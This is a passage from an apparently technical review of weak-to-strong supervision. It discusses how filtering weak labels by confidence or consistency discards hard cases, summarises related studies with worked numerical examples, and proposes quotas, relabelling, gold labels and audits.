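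The gains did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, a large commercial model. Wen and colleagues applied the relabelling method from the second row of the table to it and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the model's own preferences between answers, which were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help. They tried only this relabelling method on the model, so the result is weak evidence about other methods.

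### A short checklist

- Train a control student on equally many randomly chosen weak labels, for the same number of steps.
- Train another on random examples as difficult as the filtered ones.
- Put gold labels on the filtered examples and on random ones, and compare the two students.
- Add up every gold label the method used, including those for the supervisor and the cut-off, and train a student on them directly.
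- Report raw accuracies and the size of the gap next to PGR. Test the untrained student with worked examples in its prompt.
- With reinforcement learning, include a run with random rewards, a second model family and problems written after the model's pretraining.
- Fix all settings on separate gold labels before using the test set, then report the average and spread over several seeds.
- Try the unchanged method on a new dataset, and report accuracy by difficulty as well as overall.

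## Finding and restoring the hard cases that filtering removes

A filter can raise the overall share of correct labels while leaving the student with few hard cases and poor labels on those that remain. Suppose a developer has a pool of 8,000 routine cases and 2,000 hard ones, and keeps the 5,000 labels with the highest reliability scores.

| Cases | In the pool | Correct in the pool | Kept | Correct among those kept |
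|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 90% | 4,800 | 97% |
| Hard | 2,000 | 60% | 200 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 84% | 5,000 | 96% |

The filter raises purity from 84 to 96 per cent, but it also reduces hard cases from 20 to 4 per cent of the data, and almost a third of the labels on those that remain are wrong.

The student loses coverage because the filter discards 1,060 correct labels on hard cases along with the wrong ones. If the task has two possible answers and the errors are random, the original 2,000 hard labels are equivalent to 80 clean ones by the formula *n*(1 − 2*e*)². The 200 that remain are equivalent to only 32, so the student has less to learn from even though these labels are more accurate on average.

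The filter also keeps 60 wrong labels on hard cases because the supervisor was confident about them. High-confidence errors are more likely than low-confidence ones to follow a pattern, such as reading all sarcastic praise literally, and the filter leaves few correct labels that contradict that pattern.

Average accuracy can hide both harms when hard cases are rare in deployment. If hard cases make up 2 per cent of the student's work, and the student gets 98 per cent of routine cases right but only 60 per cent of hard ones, its average accuracy is still 97.2 per cent. If the hard cases are disguised unsafe code, which is the most important code to catch, the student misses 40 per cent of them.

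### Confidence can mislead on the hardest groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies models that decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold. A filter based on a supervisor's confidence makes the same kind of selection. The paper uses five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer, and measures accuracy separately for the groups where the clue fails.

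Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer questions, but accuracy in the worst group did not always rise. It fell on CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs and gender is the misleading clue. On three other datasets it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the questions raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group, but from 77 to 95 per cent in the second-worst.

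One of the datasets is for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may be undiagnosed.

Jones and colleagues explain the results using the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold of 1 keeps answers with a margin above 1 or below −1. If a group's margins have a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distribution, raising the threshold always increases accuracy on the kept answers when the group's overall accuracy is above 50 per cent, and always decreases it when overall accuracy is below 50 per cent. The next table shows this for three groups with normally distributed margins and a standard deviation of 1.

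| Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Share kept | Accuracy at threshold 2 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 62% | 99.8% | 24% |
| 60% | 68% | 33% | 77% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 33% | 23% | 5% |

The 60 and 40 per cent groups both nearly disappear from the data. The 60 per cent group improves, but what remains of the 40 per cent group is mostly confident errors. Real margins are not always symmetric, which may be why accuracy on some datasets both rose and fell.

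Jones and colleagues tested whether the models at least treated groups evenly by comparing them with a hypothetical selection that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst group. The gap mostly closed when the researchers trained the models to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group, and raising the threshold then helped every group at a similar rate. A developer who trains the weak supervisor could do the same, but would need to know which group each training example belongs to.

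### Stricter filtering of mathematics problems

Shi and colleagues measured which problems their consistency filter removes. The filter keeps a problem only if enough of the supervisor's ten answers agree. On MATH, the average difficulty, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 when all ten answers had to agree. The share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8 to 4.3 per cent.

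They then trained a student at each threshold. The supervisor was Llama 3 8B Instruct or DeepSeek 7B Chat, and the student was the much larger model from the same family. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Answers that must agree | Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | Llama 3 70B, MATH | DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | DeepSeek 67B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (naive) | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
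| 30% | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.2 | 22.6 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Supervisor | 74.8 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 11.4 |
| Gold labels | 80.4 | 33.2 | 75.7 | 19.6 |

Moderate filtering helped in all four settings, but strict filtering reduced or reversed the gain. On MATH, the Llama student trained only on unanimous answers did worse than both its supervisor and the naive student. The DeepSeek student did best with the loosest filter tried. Its supervisor solved only about 11 per cent of the test problems, so a strict filter probably left few examples.

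Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of difficult and varied problems. This is plausible, but a stricter threshold also shrinks the training set, and they don't report training a student on a random selection of the same size. The experiment therefore shows that overly strict filtering does harm, but not how much of the harm comes from losing hard problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose chess filter favoured easy puzzles, ran controls for both size and difficulty.

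### Letting the trained student answer the discarded questions

Shi and colleagues recover some of the discarded problems in a second stage. The trained student answers these problems, and when its answers to a problem are consistent, the most common one becomes that problem's new label. They then retrain the original large model from the start on both the kept and the relabeled problems.

On GSM8K, the Llama student's accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent with naive training to 80.3 after the first stage and 81.5 after the second. The results for both stages are the best among several thresholds, which favours the second stage because it had more threshold combinations. A fairer comparison is to count how often the second stage improved on the corresponding first-stage student.

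| Student and test | Naive | Best first stage | Best second stage | Second-stage runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 16 of 16 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 12 of 16 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 8 of 13 |

The evidence that the second stage helps is good for Llama on GSM8K, where the average gain was about 0.75 points, although many of the runs share a first-stage student and so are not independent. For Llama on MATH, the second stage usually made the student worse, so the paper's statement that it helps at every threshold is wrong there.

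The MATH scores come from a test of 500 problems, so the rise from 34.4 to 35.2 per cent represents four more correct answers. For DeepSeek, Shi and colleagues also report ten second-stage runs on a 5,000-problem test, and nine of them improved. The largest gain, from 16.8 to 20.5 per cent, followed one of the stricter first-stage filters, which had removed more good problems for the second stage to recover.

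The paper also gives conflicting figures for Llama on MATH. Naive training scores 18.2 per cent in the text but 27.2 in the tables, and the first stage appears as both 34.0 and 34.4. The figures of 27.2 and 34.4 are probably right, because they match the paper's reported PGRs. Starting from 18.2 would make the method's gain look like 17 points instead of 8.

The consistency check on the student's answers was necessary. On GSM8K, adding all the student's answers to the discarded problems lowered accuracy in three of four settings and left it unchanged in the fourth. With the check, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points in the same settings, though these gains are again the best from several thresholds.

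The second stage restored only part of the lost difficulty. In the paper's chart, the average difficulty level after this stage is at most about 3.2, compared with 3.48 in the original pool, probably because the student is also inconsistent on the hardest problems. A third round with DeepSeek, which again relabelled the leftover problems, added at most 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH.

Gains were smaller on classification tasks. On SciQ, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 88.6 per cent with naive training, 89.4 after the first stage and 89.7 after the second.

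### How much a student can learn from easy cases

Losing hard cases would matter little if easy ones taught the student the same thing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that they often do. In one of their experiments, Llama-2-70B saw questions from either high-school or college science and mathematics, then took a test of college questions. The researchers measured

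(trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

where all three scores are accuracies on the hard test. Across four datasets and several definitions of difficulty, easy data usually gave 70 to 100 per cent of the gain from hard data.

Training on easy data can even work better than training on hard data when hard questions are more difficult to label. Hase and colleagues mislabelled hard questions at twice the rate of easy ones, and easy data gave better results once the error rates reached about 10 per cent for easy questions and 20 per cent for hard ones. In the example of 10,000 cases, the kept labels are wrong on 3 per cent of routine cases and 30 per cent of hard ones. This result therefore suggests that the developer may lose little by dropping all the hard cases.

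But the training sets had only about ten examples in the prompt or 160 for fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that training on so few probably draws out knowledge the model already has instead of teaching it new skills. The benefit also shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Training on eighth-grade questions gave 74 per cent of the gain from training on college questions, and third-grade questions gave 57 per cent.

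A later test was more pessimistic. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the published answers of over 4,000 language models to estimate how hard each question is for models. Their method comes from educational testing and assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. They sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine.

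Training helped most on groups of questions similar in difficulty to the training data. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on groups of similar difficulty but poorly on the harder half. Training only on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

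The two studies may disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or question length, had little connection with how hard questions were for models. Many of the test questions that Hase and colleagues classed as hard may therefore have been easy for the model.

Kordi and colleagues' design also has weaknesses. Some groups had fewer than 80 questions, and training on so few for five passes could damage a model already trained to follow instructions. They did not train on mixtures of difficulty levels, so the study only indirectly supports keeping a range of difficulties.

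Difficulty mattered less in on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared training on school word problems with training on some of the hardest problems in a large mathematics dataset. The students' final average scores differed by less than two points. The paper still recommends a range of difficulties, because neither a problem's difficulty nor the teacher's success on it was enough to predict how useful the problem would be.

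All these researchers could measure transfer because their hard questions had known answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research tasks where human feedback is unreliable. A developer can train on easier tasks and trust that the skill carries over, but confirming this requires a way to evaluate performance on the hard task.

### When hard examples do harm

Hard examples can also make training worse. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied preference training with DPO. They split the answer pairs in half, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other. After repeating this three times, they ranked the pairs by average loss and treated those with the highest loss as the most difficult.

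Across four models and two datasets, students trained on only the easiest 50 or 60 per cent of pairs did better than students trained on all of them. The order of the pairs mattered little, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones. The best share to keep depended on the student. On one dataset, it was 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one.

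Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not necessarily mislabelled. Their evidence is that reversing the labels on the most difficult 40 per cent did not help. But if half of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would fix those and make the rest wrong, leaving just as many errors. A high loss from a model trained on other data is also a standard sign of a wrong label. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the harm comes from difficulty and how much from errors.

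The link with model size is still useful for weak supervision. A larger student may easily learn a case that is too hard for its supervisor, so the supervisor's difficulty is only a reason to distrust the label and a poor reason to drop the case from the student's training.

### A theory of keeping easy or hard examples

In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) works out the best choice for a linear student. There are *P* examples, each a list of *N* random numbers. In the classification version, the true rule divides the examples by a flat boundary. A difficulty score measures each example's distance from an estimate of that boundary, and the closest examples count as the hardest.

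| Task and labels | Amount of data | Difficulty score | Best examples to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, correct labels | *P* much larger than *N* | Perfect | About 2*N* of the hardest |
| Classification, correct labels | *P* much smaller than *N* | Perfect | The easiest 54% |
| Classification, correct labels | *P* much smaller than *N* | Poor | Everything |
| Regression, flawed labels | *P* much larger than *N* | Perfect | A tiny share, the easiest |

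The effect can be large when data are plentiful. With *N* = 40 and *P* = 4,000, the formulas give an error rate of about 2.4 per cent with all the data and 0.23 per cent with the best 80 examples. The best examples lie very close to the boundary but not on it. Examples far from it add little, because many slightly different boundaries would classify them correctly.

The last row is nearest to weak supervision. Let the true rule have length *r*. Split the labeller's rule into a part of length *a* that points in the right direction and a part of length *b* that points elsewhere. With plentiful data, training on everything gives a squared error of about

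(*r* − *a*)² + *b*²

while the best selection approaches (*r* − *a*)² alone. If both rules have length 1 and the labeller's is 36 degrees off, these come to 0.38 and 0.04. Easy examples help because the correct part of the labeller's rule has its strongest effect on them. The improvement needs enormous amounts of data, however, since the remaining excess error shrinks only as 1/√ln(*P*/*N*).

The theory thus supports keeping hard examples when their labels are right, and easy ones when labels are flawed or data are scarce. It has little bearing on lost coverage, because easy and hard examples in this model follow the same linear rule. A student that learns the rule from easy examples can apply it to all the hard ones. But sarcastic reviews follow a different rule from plain ones, so plain reviews can't replace them, however many there are. Dohmatob's best selections also rely on a difficulty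 score that points in exactly the right direction, which a developer with only weak labels can't count on having.

### Quotas, relabelling and gold labels

A quota sets how much of the filtered data must come from each difficulty level or topic, and the filter then keeps the best-scoring labels within each. In the example of 10,000 cases, a quota that restores the original 20 per cent share of hard cases would keep 4,000 routine cases and 1,000 hard ones. If the 800 added hard labels are 62 per cent correct, the full set of 1,000 is about 64 per cent correct, and the purity of the filtered data falls from 96 to about 90 per cent.

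If the errors are random, the quota is worthwhile for the hard cases because it makes their labels equivalent to about 74 clean ones instead of 32. But if they follow a pattern, the student gets 364 wrong hard labels instead of 60 and may learn the pattern more thoroughly.

The developer also needs to measure difficulty for the quota by something other than the supervisor's confidence. Sorting cases by confidence would class sarcastic reviews as easy whenever the supervisor was confidently wrong about them. Topic, source and the answers of other models are better ways to sort cases. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest caution in using human ratings of difficulty.

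Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study data with a rare group, such as cows photographed away from pastures. In their linear model, a student with enough weak labels always outperforms its supervisor if the rare group makes up the same share of both models' training data. The student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares, and it can vanish. This favours setting quotas that restore the original proportions over quotas that make all groups equal, at least if the supervisor trained on a similar mix. But the theory covers random samples from each group, not samples selected by a filter.

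Making groups equal could have another drawback. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained models to predict whether a list of numbers has an odd or even sum, with the largest number as a misleading clue. Raising the share of examples where the clue gave the right answer from 50 to 90 per cent made large enough models more likely to learn the real rule. The proposed reason is that the model learns the clue quickly, after which the examples that the clue explains have little effect on training. The result comes from one artificial task with correct labels, so it is a reason to test a quota rather than to avoid quotas in general.

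Relabelling could give the student more correct labels on hard cases. Suppose the trained student answers half of the 1,800 discarded hard cases consistently and is right on 85 per cent of those. Adding these 900 cases to the 200 that passed the filter gives the developer 1,100 hard cases, 82 per cent of them correctly labelled. Relabelling requires a second training run and many answers from a large model. It also leaves out the other 900 cases, on which the student was inconsistent, so it mainly restores moderately difficult cases.

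Liu and colleagues found that the student's confidence can be useful even without new labels. They trained the student on all the weak labels, then retrained it on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels. This consistently improved accuracy on image datasets with misleading cues such as backgrounds, and it needed no information about groups. Selecting by confidence therefore doesn't always harm rare cases. It may work better when the confidence comes from a student already trained on the whole pool.

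Gold labels on discarded cases are the most reliable remedy, but they cost the most and have several other uses. It is sensible to relabel first, then use gold labels on the cases where the student is still inconsistent. Some should also go to the hard cases that passed the filter, since they contain the 60 confident errors in the example. A quota makes most sense for groups where a gold sample shows that most discarded labels were correct.

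### Auditing what the filter dropped

To make an audit possible, the developer should save every dropped example with its weak label and score. The cheapest check needs no gold labels and compares how much of each group the filter kept:

group retention = overall retention × (share after filtering / share before)

In the example, the filter keeps 10 per cent of hard cases (50 × 4/20) and 60 per cent of routine ones. In Shi and colleagues' data, the strictest filter reduced counting and probability problems from 10.8 to 4.3 per cent of the total, so it kept them at only 40 per cent of the average rate. The same comparison is worth making by topic, length, source and weak label.

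The developer may not have thought to check the harmful groups. To find them, the developer can train a simple classifier to predict from an example's content whether the filter dropped it. If the classifier does much better than chance, the features it relies on indicate what the filter is removing. The developer can also cluster the dropped examples by similarity and read a few from each cluster.

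The next step is to obtain gold labels for a random sample of dropped cases in each group. A sample of 100 per group estimates the share of correct labels with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. In the example, the samples would show that about 80 per cent of the dropped routine labels and 59 per cent of the dropped hard ones were correct. It also helps to read the errors. If they are scattered, the labels may still be useful at a lower weight, but if they share a pattern, the cases need new labels.

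Hard cases among the kept labels also need their own sample. A random sample of 300 from the 5,000 kept labels would contain only about 12 hard cases, so the estimate of their accuracy would have a standard error of 13 points. Sampling 100 hard cases directly would show clearly that their labels are far less accurate than the overall 96 per cent.

With these samples, the developer can also plot each group's label accuracy at several cut-offs. If accuracy in a group falls as the cut-off rises, as it did for the worst group in CelebA, the developer should relabel that group or buy gold labels for it rather than filter more strictly.

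As a final check, the developer can run the random-selection control described earlier and compare the two students on gold-labelled hard cases. The comparison can show that the missing cases did not matter because the student had learned to handle them in pretraining.

When people cannot judge the hard cases, they can only compare how much of each group the filter keeps and search for unexpected groups. These checks could show, for example, that the filter kept 10 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another, but not whether the dropped labels were right.
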